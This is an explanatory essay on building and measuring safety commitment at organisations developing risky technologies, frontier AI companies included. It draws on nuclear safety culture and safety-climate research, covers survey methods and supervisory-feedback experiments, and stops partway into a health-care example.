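# Cultivating safety commitment among developers of powerful technologies

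## What safety commitment means and what shapes it

Safety commitment is the willingness of the people and organisations that develop a technology to give up speed, money or status to manage its risks. It matters wherever a product can do great harm and its makers gain by shipping it soon. Nuclear engineers and aircraft manufacturers have dealt with this problem for decades, and frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face it too. Laws and inspections help keep such technologies safe, but developers usually see more than outsiders do, and see it sooner, so safety also depends a good deal on how developers act on what they know.

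A hypothetical case shows when safety commitment matters. A team at a frontier AI company is testing a model a week before launch. The model is supposed to refuse requests for help with dangerous pathogens, but it helps in 6 of 200 trials, and nobody on the team knows why. The test itself may be faulty. Finding the cause would take about three weeks, and the company has already announced the launch date.

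Safety commitment is distinct from technical skill and from compliance with rules. Suppose a model fails in 3% of trials, company policy allows up to 5%, and investigating the cause would delay the launch by three weeks. Launching on schedule would comply with the policy. Technical skill determines whether the team could find the cause if it tried. Commitment is whether the team, and the managers above it, will accept the delay to find out what they are about to release. A highly skilled team may launch without investigating, and a committed team without the skill may spend the three weeks on the wrong experiment. A committed team may still launch the model, since the investigation might clear it completely.

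Nuclear safety experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) drew much the same distinctions in *Safety Culture* (1991). They wrote that success depends on both commitment and competence, and that good practices are not enough if staff apply them mechanically. They wanted operators to declare that safety would, if necessary, override production and project schedules. They also expected the standard reply, "But this is what we do already", so they included lists of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves.

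### Chernobyl and the idea of a safety culture

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was trying to define its own term, "safety culture". The term first appeared in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which left its meaning open. The group worked on the report with Soviet experts, who presented their account of the 26 April 1986 accident at the review meeting in Vienna that August.

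Five years later, in 1991, the IAEA group defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". It is the values, beliefs and habits about risk that people in an organisation share. For the team with the odd test result, "warranted by their significance" is the important phrase, because it means that six failures deserve attention in proportion to what they might mean, however close the launch is. One stubborn engineer can hold that view alone, but in a good safety culture her colleagues would share it, and she would not need to be stubborn to get the failures taken seriously.

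In 1986 the advisory group's conclusions focused on the actions of the reactor's operators. After Soviet studies revealed new facts, the IAEA (1993) shifted the emphasis to the faulty design of the control rods. The group kept safety culture as an explanation but widened it beyond the operators. In a passage that *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) quotes, the revised report attributes the accident to deficient safety culture "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations". The concept therefore covers the people who build a technology as well as those who run it, which is why it applies to AI developers. According to *Three Decades after Chernobyl*, much of the later literature missed the correction and continued to blame human error and broken procedures. A sceptic could argue that safety culture may not explain very much if it remained the explanation after such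 a large change in the known facts.

### What a company states and what it enacts

Nobody can observe values and beliefs directly, so psychologists who study workplaces mostly use questionnaires to measure safety climate, which is workers' shared perception of how much priority safety really gets. In *Safety Climate in Organizations*, Griffin and Curcuruto (2016) describe climate as a snapshot of the surface of a culture at a given moment. They concede that much research conflates the two, and that many surveys of "culture" measure climate.

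The word "really" in that definition separates an organisation's enacted priority, which is what it puts first in its decisions, from its stated priority, which is what it says comes first. In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) explain that workers tell the two apart by watching for a pattern, because safety competes with speed every day and a single procedure cannot show which one managers put first. If managers repeatedly ignore safety issues, or attend to them only when production allows, workers conclude that the company will reward speed over caution, and they act on that.

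The team in the example will settle its question by remembering what happened to the last two people who asked for a delay, rather than by rereading the company's published principles. If both were warmly thanked but the launches went ahead on the original dates, the team knows that the company puts the schedule first in practice. This gap between stated and actual priorities is an old problem. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on health and safety at work, describes organisations that declare safety a key value and then build reward structures that promote the opposite.

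Outsiders mostly have to judge a company's commitment by the priority it says it gives safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies in which twelve AI companies set out how they will assess and limit severe risks. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Higher scores could rest on thin evidence. xAI received 50% for stated commitment based on a sentence declaring that it "seriously considers safety and security" while developing its models. Such scores reflect how much a company has written down and are weak evidence, in either direction, of what its staff would do a week before a deadline.

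### Profession, employer and public

What the staff would do depends heavily on what they expect of one another. A social norm is a shared expectation about what people in a group do, or ought to do. Expectation alone does not make people comply. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, they must also prefer to conform provided others do. Five engineers may each be ready to ask for a delay if the others would back them. But if each doubts that the others would, all five keep quiet and the team approves the launch, even though they privately favour waiting.

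Their profession is one source of such expectations. An engineer learned some idea of what a competent researcher does with an unexplained result from teachers and colleagues, well before she joined her current company. She will take it to her next job, so it gives her some independence from her present manager. Whether it makes her more cautious depends on the profession. AI research took many of its habits from academic computer science, which rewards new results, and from start-ups, which reward speed. A researcher can therefore meet those standards fully and still release a system too early.

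The employer has more immediate influence through pay, promotion, the launch calendar and, above all, the team leader's reaction when someone brings up the six failures. Zohar and Luria argue that a supervisor's praise and criticism probably shape behaviour more than company-wide rewards do, because they are frequent and immediate, while a pay review is months away.

The public, including customers, journalists and relatives, does not know about the test, so it influences the team mainly through members' idea of how their decision would look if it became public. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* argues that regulation might delay AI research only weakly, whereas stigma could delay it strongly because researchers sensitive to social pressure would leave the field. That is speculation, and stigma has a weakness as a way to build commitment, because the people who minded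 disapproval would leave and the decision about the six failures would fall to those who did not. Fear of exposure can also give a team a reason to avoid putting a bad result in writing.

### What others do and what one ought to do

All of these groups convey two kinds of expectation, which can conflict. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished descriptive norms, about what most people do, from injunctive norms, about what most people approve or disapprove of. "Other labs launch with results like this" is descriptive and "Nobody should launch with a result like this" is injunctive, and both may be true at the same company at the same time.

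A field experiment shows why the difference matters for changing behaviour. Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona were stealing an estimated ton or more of fossil wood a month, and the park had put up signs lamenting the losses. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, laid 20 marked pieces of wood along each of three paths, put up different signs, and counted how many pieces were gone after two hours. Visitors took 7.92% of the pieces when told that many past visitors had removed wood, and 1.67% when asked not to remove any. With positively worded versions of the two messages, they took about 5%. Cialdini and colleagues' explanation is that complaining about how many people misbehave also tells the audience that misbehaving is normal.

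The percentages rest on small numbers, roughly 19 pieces out of 240 against 5 out of 300, and the difference between the two descriptive signs could have been chance. A tourist taking a stone also differs greatly from a team deciding on a launch, but the mechanism is easy to recognise. When a senior researcher complains to the team that every lab cuts this corner, the team may well take this criticism as permission. If the team launches and nothing bad happens, the next unexplained 3% will look more ordinary. This is how normalisation of deviance starts, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety standards because no disaster has followed it.

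### Rules and how developers take them

Seth Baum's *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures, such as stricter rules, impose constraints or incentives on developers whether or not they care about safety, so they generally need a way to check compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures aim to make developers want to build safely. Baum's examples include cultivating norms within AI communities, choosing messengers whom developers respect, framing safe design so that it appeals to them, and attaching stigma to harmful systems.

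Baum thought that earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures, and argued that intrinsic ones matter at least as much because people's reaction to a rule can decide whether it works. Baum notes that laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. By contrast, some people believe that a constitutional amendment to ban flag burning in the United States would lead to more burnt flags, because burning one would become a protest against the ban.

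Suppose the company in the example lowers its limit from 5% to 2%. A team that finds the new limit sensible will investigate its six failures, and next time will probably mention a 1.9% result as well. A team that thinks the limit came from people who do not understand models can instead reread the six transcripts and decide that three are "ambiguous". It can then report a failure rate of 1.5%, and an auditor who sees only that figure would find nothing wrong.

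Baum's two examples illustrate the argument, but neither proves much. The flag-burning example is a guess about a ban that does not exist. The dog law applies on public pavements, where neighbours can see, so owners may comply more out of embarrassment than conviction. AI companies lack this advantage, because outsiders don't see when a transcript is relabelled. If embarrassment is the main reason owners comply, that strengthens Baum's argument for AI developers, because their own attitude to a rule matters most where other people are least able to see what they do, such as inside a testing team.

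### The doubt about incentives

There is a serious argument that focusing on attitudes is misplaced. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reviewed well-known disasters for lessons about AI and found that people inside the organisations often knew of the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn against treating culture like an operating system that managers can install.

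One of their cases is close to the invented one. The risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that the bank's bond holdings were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department then changed core assumptions in the bank's risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run by its depositors. The bank was able to detect the risk, but Kroll and colleagues argue that the warning went unheeded because the bank pursued short-term profit and its culture rejected news that threatened growth. They find similar pressure at Chernobyl, where the plant delayed a planned safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could have power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift did not recognise the resulting hazard.

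The team's commitment may therefore have no effect. All five engineers might speak up, and the company might still launch because its revenue targets depend on the date or because a rival is about to release something better. Kroll and colleagues consider permission to object a poor substitute for power over the outcome. The outcome depends on whether the organisation agreed in advance to treat a certain kind of concern as decisive, or debates it afresh each time. If the debate happens a week before launch, production pressure, the push to meet schedules and beat competitors, will usually decide it.

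That is a strong objection to relying on the good intentions of junior staff, but less clearly an objection to commitment as such. Somebody designs the bonus scheme and sets the revenue targets, and an advance agreement to stop a launch is itself a promise to bear a cost. The IAEA group said managers have a duty not to base incentives on production alone. So the disagreement is partly about whose commitment matters and how much commercial pressure it can withstand. Disasters provide lopsided evidence on the second point because inquiries study failures. Nobody will hold an inquiry if the team takes its three weeks, finds the fault and launches late.

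## Measuring commitment inside an organisation

A company can gauge its teams' commitment to safety without waiting for a disaster by asking staff what their managers do when safety conflicts with a deadline, and by recording how such conflicts end. Neither source is good enough alone, because staff may be afraid to answer honestly and managers may edit the records to look better. Surveys are better studied than records. Psychologists have built and tested safety climate questionnaires since at least 1980, mostly in factories and other industrial workplaces.

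### Choosing the questions

Zohar and Luria published a scale suited to measuring safety commitment inside an organisation. It has 16 statements about top management and 16 about the worker's direct supervisor, and workers rate each from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Researchers have used it in many industries, so there is precedent for using it in a new one. *Multilevel Safety Climate in the UK Rail Industry*, for instance, tested it on rail infrastructure workers.

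The statements describe things that a worker can see a manager do. One about supervisors reads "Refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule". Two about top management are "Considers safety when setting production speed and schedules" and "Gives safety personnel the power they need to do their job". An AI company could adapt them like this:

- My team lead refuses to skip planned safety tests when a launch is running late.
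- Executives allow time for unexpected test results when they set launch dates.
- Executives let the safety team delay a launch.

An engineer can answer the adapted items from memory. "My team lead cares about safety" is a worse item, because nearly every team lead would claim to care and the engineer would have to guess who meant it. The adapted items also describe situations where safety conflicts with something else the manager wants. However, the evidence for the scale comes from the original items, so an AI company would have to test the new ones on its own staff.

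A survey of safety commitment should not ask how dangerous the work is. Beus et al. (2019) point out that you can tell little about a job's safety climate from how risky the job is, and that including questions about risk distorts the scale's correlations with other variables. For example, employees at the most careful company in the industry might correctly agree that "Our next model could help someone make a pathogen."

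Zohar and Luria's scale also included items about talk, such as whether the supervisor often discusses safety during the week. Scores on the scale's three themes correlated above .80, so workers who rated their managers highly for talking mostly rated them highly for acting too. Managers who talk about safety may also act on it, or a worker's general impression of the boss may affect every answer. An AI company can't tell which from the average score, so it should also report the items about schedules separately.

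The survey can be short. When Zohar and Luria cut each half of their questionnaire from 27 items to 16, the short and long versions correlated at .94 or higher. They also left negatively worded items out of the supervisor scale, because workers were reluctant to answer them.

### Surveying by team

Zohar and Luria surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 factories, with a response rate of 88%. Workers filled in anonymous forms in the dining hall or training room, either during working hours or with pay for the extra time, and the researchers collected the forms on the spot. Anyone could decline by staying away, and managers could not find out who had come. Managers got feedback at a workshop after the researchers had analysed all the data.

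An AI company could hire outside researchers to do the same, or use internal auditors who report to the board and not to the head of research. The form should include a team code, because the analysis depends on grouping people who see the same manager's reactions. This grouping is harder than it was in a factory, because an engineer may report to one manager and take daily direction from another. In that case, the relevant "team lead" is whoever decides whether an odd test result holds up the work. The company should invite everyone to take part, because a sample of a six-person team would include too few people to represent the team.

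### Checking whether a team agrees

Climate is a shared perception, so before reporting a team's average the company has to check that its members share one. The usual index, r_wg, compares the spread of the team's answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the team's scores and σ² is the variance if every answer were equally likely. With A answer options, σ² = (A² − 1)/12, which for a five-point scale is (25 − 1)/12 = 2. An index of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means the answers are as scattered as random ones. Zohar and Luria give .70 as the usual threshold for agreement.

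Two invented teams of six both answer the item about skipped tests. The evaluation team's scores are 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 3. Their mean is 4, and their squared distances from it add up to 2. Dividing by 5, one fewer than the number of people, gives a variance of 0.4, so r_wg = 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. The company can report a climate score of 4 for this team.

The product team's scores are 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The mean is 3, the squared distances from it add up to 18 and the variance is 3.6, so r_wg = 1 − 3.6/2 = −0.8. The negative value means these answers are more scattered than random ones would be. The team has no shared climate to report, and the mean doesn't indicate mild indifference, since nobody gave a 3. The split is still worth reporting. The team lead may have delayed a launch over three people's concerns and brushed aside the concerns of the other three, and a neutral interviewer could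 find out whether that happened.

Zohar and Luria had doubts about the index and used the plain standard deviation to measure how strongly a group agreed. One problem is that the index compares answers with random ones spread across the whole scale, while people tend to use only part of it. If staff at this company almost never go below 3, the fair comparison is with random answers across three options, for which σ² is about 0.67. The same answers then give the evaluation team an index of 0.4 instead of 0.8, well below the threshold.

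The index can also overstate agreement, especially in the version for scales with several items. If the average single-item index is r and the scale has J items, the combined index is Jr/(Jr + 1 − r). Sixteen items that average only 0.2 therefore produce a combined index of 0.8. Zohar and Luria's median of .80 for supervisor scores comes from a version for several items, so it is a weaker result than the evaluation team's 0.8 on one question.

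Small teams cause a different difficulty because one answer can change the index sharply. If the evaluation team member who answered 3 had answered 1, the index would drop from 0.8 to about 0.07. On a safety team, a stray answer that would be a nuisance in most opinion research may come from the only person who saw the failed test, so a company should look into low agreement before it drops the team from the results.

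### Comparing teams and managers, then repeating

Scoring supervisors and top management separately lets a company see at which level safety loses priority. If a team gives its lead 4.4 and the executives 2.3, its engineers expect the lead to back them and the executives to overrule the lead, so training team leads would not solve the problem. If the scores were reversed, the problem would be within that team. Zohar and Luria suggest also surveying supervisors about middle and top managers. At an AI company, team leads would rate the research directors and the directors would rate the executives.

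In the factories Zohar and Luria studied, group scores and company scores correlated at only .41. Among groups whose score differed from the company's by at least one standard deviation, 84.2% scored higher, which the researchers took to mean that supervisors were more committed than top management. They suspected that senior managers tolerate an unusually strict supervisor as long as the strictness takes little time or money. If so, a team's good score could be misleading, because a lead who insists on an extra afternoon of testing may never have asked for three extra weeks.

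Differences between groups were smaller where work was routine and detailed procedures left supervisors little discretion. Frontier AI research is far from routine, so a company-wide average probably hides larger differences between groups there than it did in a food factory.

The company should then repeat the survey with the same items. In their meta-analysis *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found that a climate score predicted injuries less well as more time passed after the survey. They couldn't say how long a score stays useful. A company that reorganises its teams every few months should probably survey them twice a year, because an older score may describe a team that no longer exists.

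### What the scores predict

The scores are useful only if they correspond to something outside the questionnaire, which Zohar and Luria checked in two ways. A safety inspector audited each factory, and top-management scores correlated at .46 with the audit results. Observers also made seven randomly timed visits to each work group over the three months after the survey, and supervisor scores correlated at .38 with the share of observed behaviour that was safe. These correlations are moderate, but they are more convincing because they don't depend on workers' reports of their own conduct.

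*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, is the main source on accidents and injuries. It found that a better climate goes with fewer injuries, with a correlation of −.39 for groups (13 samples, 421 groups) but only −.14 for individuals (27 samples, 27,639 people). The correlation is probably stronger for groups because averaging removes personal quirks, and because injuries are so rare that one person's record contains little information. Either way, the result supports surveying by team.

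A correlation of −.39 corresponds to about 15% of the variation in injuries between groups, which is useful but leaves most of the variation to other factors, such as machinery, staffing and luck. Some of the correlation may also come from the effect of injuries on survey answers. Many of the underlying studies compared a climate survey with injuries that had already happened, and workers who have just seen a colleague hurt may rate their managers lower because of it.

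Beus and colleagues therefore separated the two directions:

| What came first | What it predicted | Samples | Groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Group climate | 10 | 251 | −.29 |
| Group climate | Injuries | 11 | 448 | −.24 |
| Perceived management commitment | Injuries | 10 | 431 | −.30 |

Injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, though Beus and colleagues call the difference very small. For a company that wants a warning, the more appropriate figure is the correlation for climate predicting injuries, −.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. The results also differed widely between settings. 95% of true correlations should fall between −.65 and .18, so in some workplaces a good climate score may not predict injuries at all.

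The last row is the most encouraging for this topic, because perceived management commitment was the only part of climate whose range, −.41 to −.18, excluded zero. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites both meta-analyses as evidence that climate is a robust predictor of safety outcomes, though "robust" seems generous for the forward-looking correlation. None of these figures shows that commitment prevents injuries, since a well-funded factory might have both better managers and newer machines.

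### Closer to catastrophe: chemical plants

Factory injuries are an imperfect analogy for the risks of frontier AI. A worker who ignores the rules on protective gloves may lose a finger, so caution is partly self-interest, whereas an AI team that releases a dangerous model mostly endangers strangers. Fires and toxic releases at chemical plants are a closer analogy because they arise from a complex process and can harm people beyond the site.

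In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) analysed how 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer answered 12 questions about safety procedures. Two of the questions came from a survey of BP's US refineries that followed the 2005 explosion at its Texas City plant. They compared each site's answers with its records of environmental releases, fires and explosions, and property damage for the year before the survey and the year after.

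Three items stood out. Sites where staff agreed that "We do a good job of routine housekeeping" had fewer minor fires and explosions in the following year (correlation −.44). Sites where staff said that health and safety problems were corrected promptly also had fewer minor fires and explosions afterwards (−.34), and fewer of the more serious environmental releases (−.29). Staff reports of systems to prevent large backlogs were correlated only with releases that had already happened.

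The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Twelve questions, three kinds of incident, four grades of severity and two time periods give 288 correlations. Fifteen were significant at the conventional 5% level, and about 14 would be expected by chance alone. Only five of the fifteen concerned incidents after the survey, and the paper mentions no correction for the number of tests. All fifteen involve the same three questions and run in the expected direction, which counts in the study's favour. But one fire could count in several categories, so the results are not independent, and some clustering would be likely even by chance.

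The item closest to measuring commitment asked whether operators had the power to act, including by shutting down, when safety devices failed. It predicted none of the incidents. Payne and colleagues suggest that such items failed because sites hardly differed on them. That may be true of the item about stopping to assess hazards, but the shutdown item varied between sites as much as any question in the survey. It may have failed because staff don't know how much power they have until somebody tries to use it.

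The most useful lesson for an AI company is probably to ask engineers about neglect they can see, such as whether broken safety tests stay broken and whether anyone reads the transcripts that a monitoring system has flagged. Engineers can answer these questions more reliably than questions about what an executive would do in a crisis.

### The EU's indicators of a healthy risk culture

Staff surveys also appear in AI policy. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture". Measure 8.3 lists seven examples of indicators, joined by "and/or", so no single one is compulsory. The right-hand columns below suggest evidence a company could offer for each indicator and what that evidence would miss.

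| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | Possible evidence | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Talks and messages to staff | Whether their decisions matched |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Minutes with objections and replies | Objections that nobody dared to make |
| Incentives and independence discourage risk assessors from taking excessive risks | Bonus rules and reporting lines | Informal rewards, such as a place on the next big project |
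| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Scores and response rates by team | Whether a concern ever changes a launch |
| Staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on reports | Number of reports, reply times and outcomes | Concerns that staff raised only in conversation |
| The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year | Dated notices and a public policy | Whether anyone trusts the policy |
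| The company does not retaliate against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities | Later pay, ratings and departures of those people | People who resigned without reporting |

Some indicators require much more change from a company than others. A company can meet the whistleblower policy indicator by sending one email a year, while changing the bonus rules might affect every launch. The survey indicator usefully measures whether people can speak up, but a company could score perfectly on it and still launch on schedule every time. Adding two or three items about schedules from Zohar and Luria's scale would fill much of that gap at almost no expense.

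There are no known published results of a staff safety survey at a frontier AI company. Some companies may well run such surveys privately, and the Code does not ask them to publish the answers. The nearest public material concerns policies. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies, asked about whistleblowing policies, OpenAI linked to a public one, xAI replied that its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees, and Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. For a later round of ratings, the institute judged reporting culture from public incidents and published policies, and an outsider can do little more without hearing from the staff.

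Publication would also have a drawback, because the organisation would want to defend a public score. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the questions, the method and the response rate, and give the full results to the board and an independent assessor.

### How a survey can mislead

People who fear being identified will give safe answers or none. Anonymity is hard to achieve in a team of six, where a job title and start date can be enough to identify someone and colleagues often recognise each other's writing in a comment box. Zohar and Luria's precautions addressed much of this problem. Their paper forms had a response rate of 88%, compared with 51% for Payne and colleagues' online survey, but the two studies differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to anonymity.

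The agreement index can expose individual respondents. A team lead who sees an average of 3.7 and almost no agreement can work out that one person gave a very low score, and may wonder who. Team leads should therefore get results only for larger groups or combined over several rounds, while the auditors keep the detail.

Fear also affects injury records. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. If workers hide the most injuries where the safety climate is worst, those workplaces will look safer than they are, and the published correlations will understate the real link between climate and injuries. In an AI company, the same fear would keep near misses out of the log, so a clean log could mean either that nothing went wrong or that people were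 afraid to report it.

Managers may also coach the answers. The studies above document no coaching, but the factories in Zohar and Luria's study were taking part in research, and their managers had less to gain from a high score than a manager whose bonus depends on it. Coaching can be as subtle as a team lead remarking, the day before the survey, that low scores last year led to a lot of tedious meetings. The agreement index can't detect coaching, because six identical scores of 5 give a perfect 1 whether or not the answers are sincere. Keeping survey scores out of pay and promotion decisions removes the main motive. If a team's score jumps while its records stay the same, an auditor should ask why.

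The hardest problem is that the disasters a company most wants to prevent are too rare to show whether a survey can predict them. Payne and colleagues had two years of records from 62 sites, but still had to leave out the most severe class of incident, which included property damage above $150,000, because there were too few cases. Suppose ten AI companies each had a 2% chance of a catastrophe every year. On average, there would be one catastrophe in five years, too few to show whether low scores predicted it. Waiting longer doesn't help much, because the scores become outdated.

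Near misses and minor incidents are more common, so researchers could use them instead, but a team that reports more of them may be either more careless or more honest. Observed behaviour is a better test, as in Zohar and Luria's random visits. An auditor at an AI company could pick seven evaluation reports at random from each team and check that the final figure includes every failed trial. This would catch a team that had relabelled its failures as "ambiguous", and over a year or two it would show whether teams with good climate scores report more faithfully.

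### Records to set beside the survey

The easiest measure to start with is the time taken to answer a concern, and Payne and colleagues' findings on prompt correction and backlogs give it some support. This time should run from when somebody raises the concern to when that person receives a decision with reasons, so an automatic acknowledgement does not count. The company should report the slowest cases as well as the typical one, because the median can be two days even when a serious concern has been open for ninety.

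Launch delays are a more direct measure of commitment, but a simple count misleads because a company with no delays may have found no problems, and one with five may just be badly organised. A better measure is a log of every conflict between safety and the schedule, showing which took priority. Zohar and Luria report an earlier study of theirs on army units, in which the share of such conflicts that leaders decided in favour of safety predicted the climate score, and the consistency of those decisions predicted how much soldiers agreed. The person who raises the concern should open the log entry, because a manager who decides what counts as a conflict can control the result.

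Suppose one year's log holds twelve conflicts, and the company launched on time in all of them. Yet staff rated its executives 4.3 for allowing time for unexpected results. The twelve concerns may have been minor, most staff may not have heard of them, or people may have been afraid to answer candidly. An auditor can learn a lot by reading the twelve files and talking to the people who opened them.

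The staff and computing power that go to safety are harder for a company to fake, but it can easily change what it counts as safety work. Measure 8.2 of the EU Code calls for signatories to oversee the people, money, information and computing power available to those who manage severe risks. A company needs to define safety work before measuring it, or it can raise the figure by relabelling a spam-filtering team as a safety team. It should also report the amount of each resource that goes to safety and the share of the total. If total computing power triples while safety's share falls from 5% to 4%, safety researchers have 2.4 times as much as before, and the company can truthfully announce a record investment in safety even though it has given safety a lower priority.

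## Changing priorities through leaders and daily supervision

If a survey shows that staff think the schedule comes first, a company can try to change what managers ask about, reward and overlook when safety and the schedule conflict. Experiments in factories suggest that this can work within months and at little cost. Results from health care are weaker, and frontier AI research differs enough from both settings that copying the method directly would be unwise.

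Staff work out a manager's priorities largely from ordinary conversation. Suppose the lead of the team with six unexplained failures asks every morning whether the launch is on track, and ends the weekly meeting by reminding everyone to be careful. The lead never tells anyone to ignore the failures, but the engineers can guess whether a late launch or a superficial investigation would bother the lead more. According to conference slides by the psychologist Dov Zohar (2014), workers want to know whether they would be better off cutting corners and working faster.

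If managers do nothing, workers often neglect safety precautions. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) explains why. Being careful takes time and effort today, while its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. People give too much weight to the immediate effort and underestimate the chance that a rare accident will happen to them. Whenever a shortcut ends well, the time they saved rewards them for taking it. A supervisor's praise or annoyance can outweigh these incentives because it is immediate too.

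### A randomised trial in a metal plant

*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) tested this idea at a company that built steel and aluminium sections for large metal structures. Its manufacturing division had 364 workers in 26 teams, each with its own supervisor. The researchers randomly assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to a control group. One supervisor due to get feedback was about to retire and declined, so the researchers moved his team to the control group and randomly chose a supervisor from that group to receive feedback instead.

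The feedback came from workers, whom students phoned at random times during the working day to ask about their last conversation with their supervisor. Workers rated six statements from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for how important each matter had seemed to the supervisor. Two statements concerned safety, two speed and two teamwork. One safety statement was "Made me feel that he cares about my safety", and one speed statement was "Spoke about timetables, hard work, pushing forward or making progress". The students interviewed seven to nine workers from every team, including the control teams, and repeated the exercise six weeks later.

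After each round of interviews, each supervisor in the feedback group had a 30-to-45-minute session in their own office. A graduate student with about an hour's training showed the supervisor a graph with three bars, for safety, speed and teamwork, along with the average for the other supervisors in the group. The supervisor then chose a target for each bar. The student gave no advice on the targets, and the company's management did not see anyone's results. The intervention, including both sessions, took 12 weeks.

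Conversations changed after a single session. Between the two rounds of interviews, the average safety rating in the feedback group rose from 1.84 to 2.78, and the speed rating fell from 2.27 to 1.41. In the control group, the safety rating rose from 1.68 to 1.89, and the speed rating hardly changed.

Workers also filled in anonymous questionnaires six to eight weeks before and after the intervention. Two outside safety consultants, who did not know which group each team was in, inspected every team before and after and scored its protection against hazards the team itself could control.

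| Measure | Feedback group, before and after | Control group, before and after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32, 3.93 | 3.19, 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Safe behaviour, by workers' own account (1–5) | 2.81, 3.20 | 2.75, 2.93 | +0.21 |
| Teamwork (1–5) | 2.92, 3.44 | 2.67, 2.71 | +0.48 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75, 2.37 | 2.73, 2.64 | −0.29 |
| Safety inspection (1–10) | 6.01, 7.79 | 6.23, 6.09 | +1.92 |

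The difference in climate is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is a lot for two short meetings. Zohar and Polachek measured effect sizes by how much more variation their model explained when the two groups were allowed to change by different amounts. The increase was 15 percentage points for climate, 18 for teamwork, 12 for workload and 8 for safe behaviour.

The inspection scores are the most persuasive result, because the consultants had no supervisor to please and did not know who had received feedback. But the scores also have the weakest statistical support. With only 26 teams, the difference was significant at the usual 5% level, while the questionnaire results were significant at the 0.1% level.

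Other weaknesses make it risky to rely on this trial alone. It took place in one plant, and a change of ownership forced the researchers to cancel a follow-up planned for a year later, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Supervisors knew from the opening meeting that the project was meant to make safety more prominent in their conversations. The paper gives no production figures, so a company can't tell how the extra caution affected output. Some average ratings for teamwork messages were impossible, as low as 0.77 on a scale that starts at 1, and the results tables list 342 people although only 313 completed both questionnaires. Readers have little reason to trust the teamwork ratings until someone explains them. The safety and speed ratings are possible values, and they fit the inspection results.

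### Weekly feedback with the boss watching

An earlier experiment in a metal-processing plant, reported in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), put more pressure on supervisors. They received weekly feedback on how often their conversations with workers dealt with safety. Their bosses, the section managers, saw the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety was a high priority. The section managers also learned to interview workers so that feedback could continue after the researchers left. Safety came up in 9% of conversations at the start and in an average of 58% later. Minor injuries fell in the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback, while results in the 18 control groups stayed the same.

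This experiment has the advantage over the later one that it counted injuries, although it can't separate the effect of the figures from the effect of a boss who had started asking about them. Zohar and Polachek kept the figures private and still got a large change, so close supervision of supervisors may not be necessary, at least for the first few months. But their plant's manufacturing manager had announced the project in person, so the supervisors had little reason to think management was indifferent.

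Zohar and Luria (2003) extended the method to an oil refinery, a plant making pasta and baked goods, and a dairy plant, and this time senior managers received regular summaries. In the refining section, the share of supervisors' conversations that covered safety rose from about 35% to 50% during the three-month intervention and reached about 70% in the four months after it. They take the continued rise as a sign that senior managers had changed what they expected of supervisors. This is plausible, but they describe no control groups, so something else at the plants may have caused the rise.

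The dairy plant is the most instructive case for an AI company because the method worked least well there. Workers were supposed to keep certain doors shut, which meant stopping a cart or forklift twice at every doorway. Even at the end, observers found doors propped open about 40% of the time, a worse result than for precautions that took less effort. Supervisors at this plant also received feedback on how often they discussed product quality. They began to talk more about both quality and safety, but they discussed quality more often throughout. A manager can therefore talk about safety much more than before without giving it higher priority.

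### A broader programme in health care

Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, tried to influence senior managers, supervisors and colleagues all at once. They worked with five Dutch health care organisations, and the aim was to protect employees, from back injuries as well as stress, rather than patients. The programme lasted six months and had three rounds, each with the same parts:

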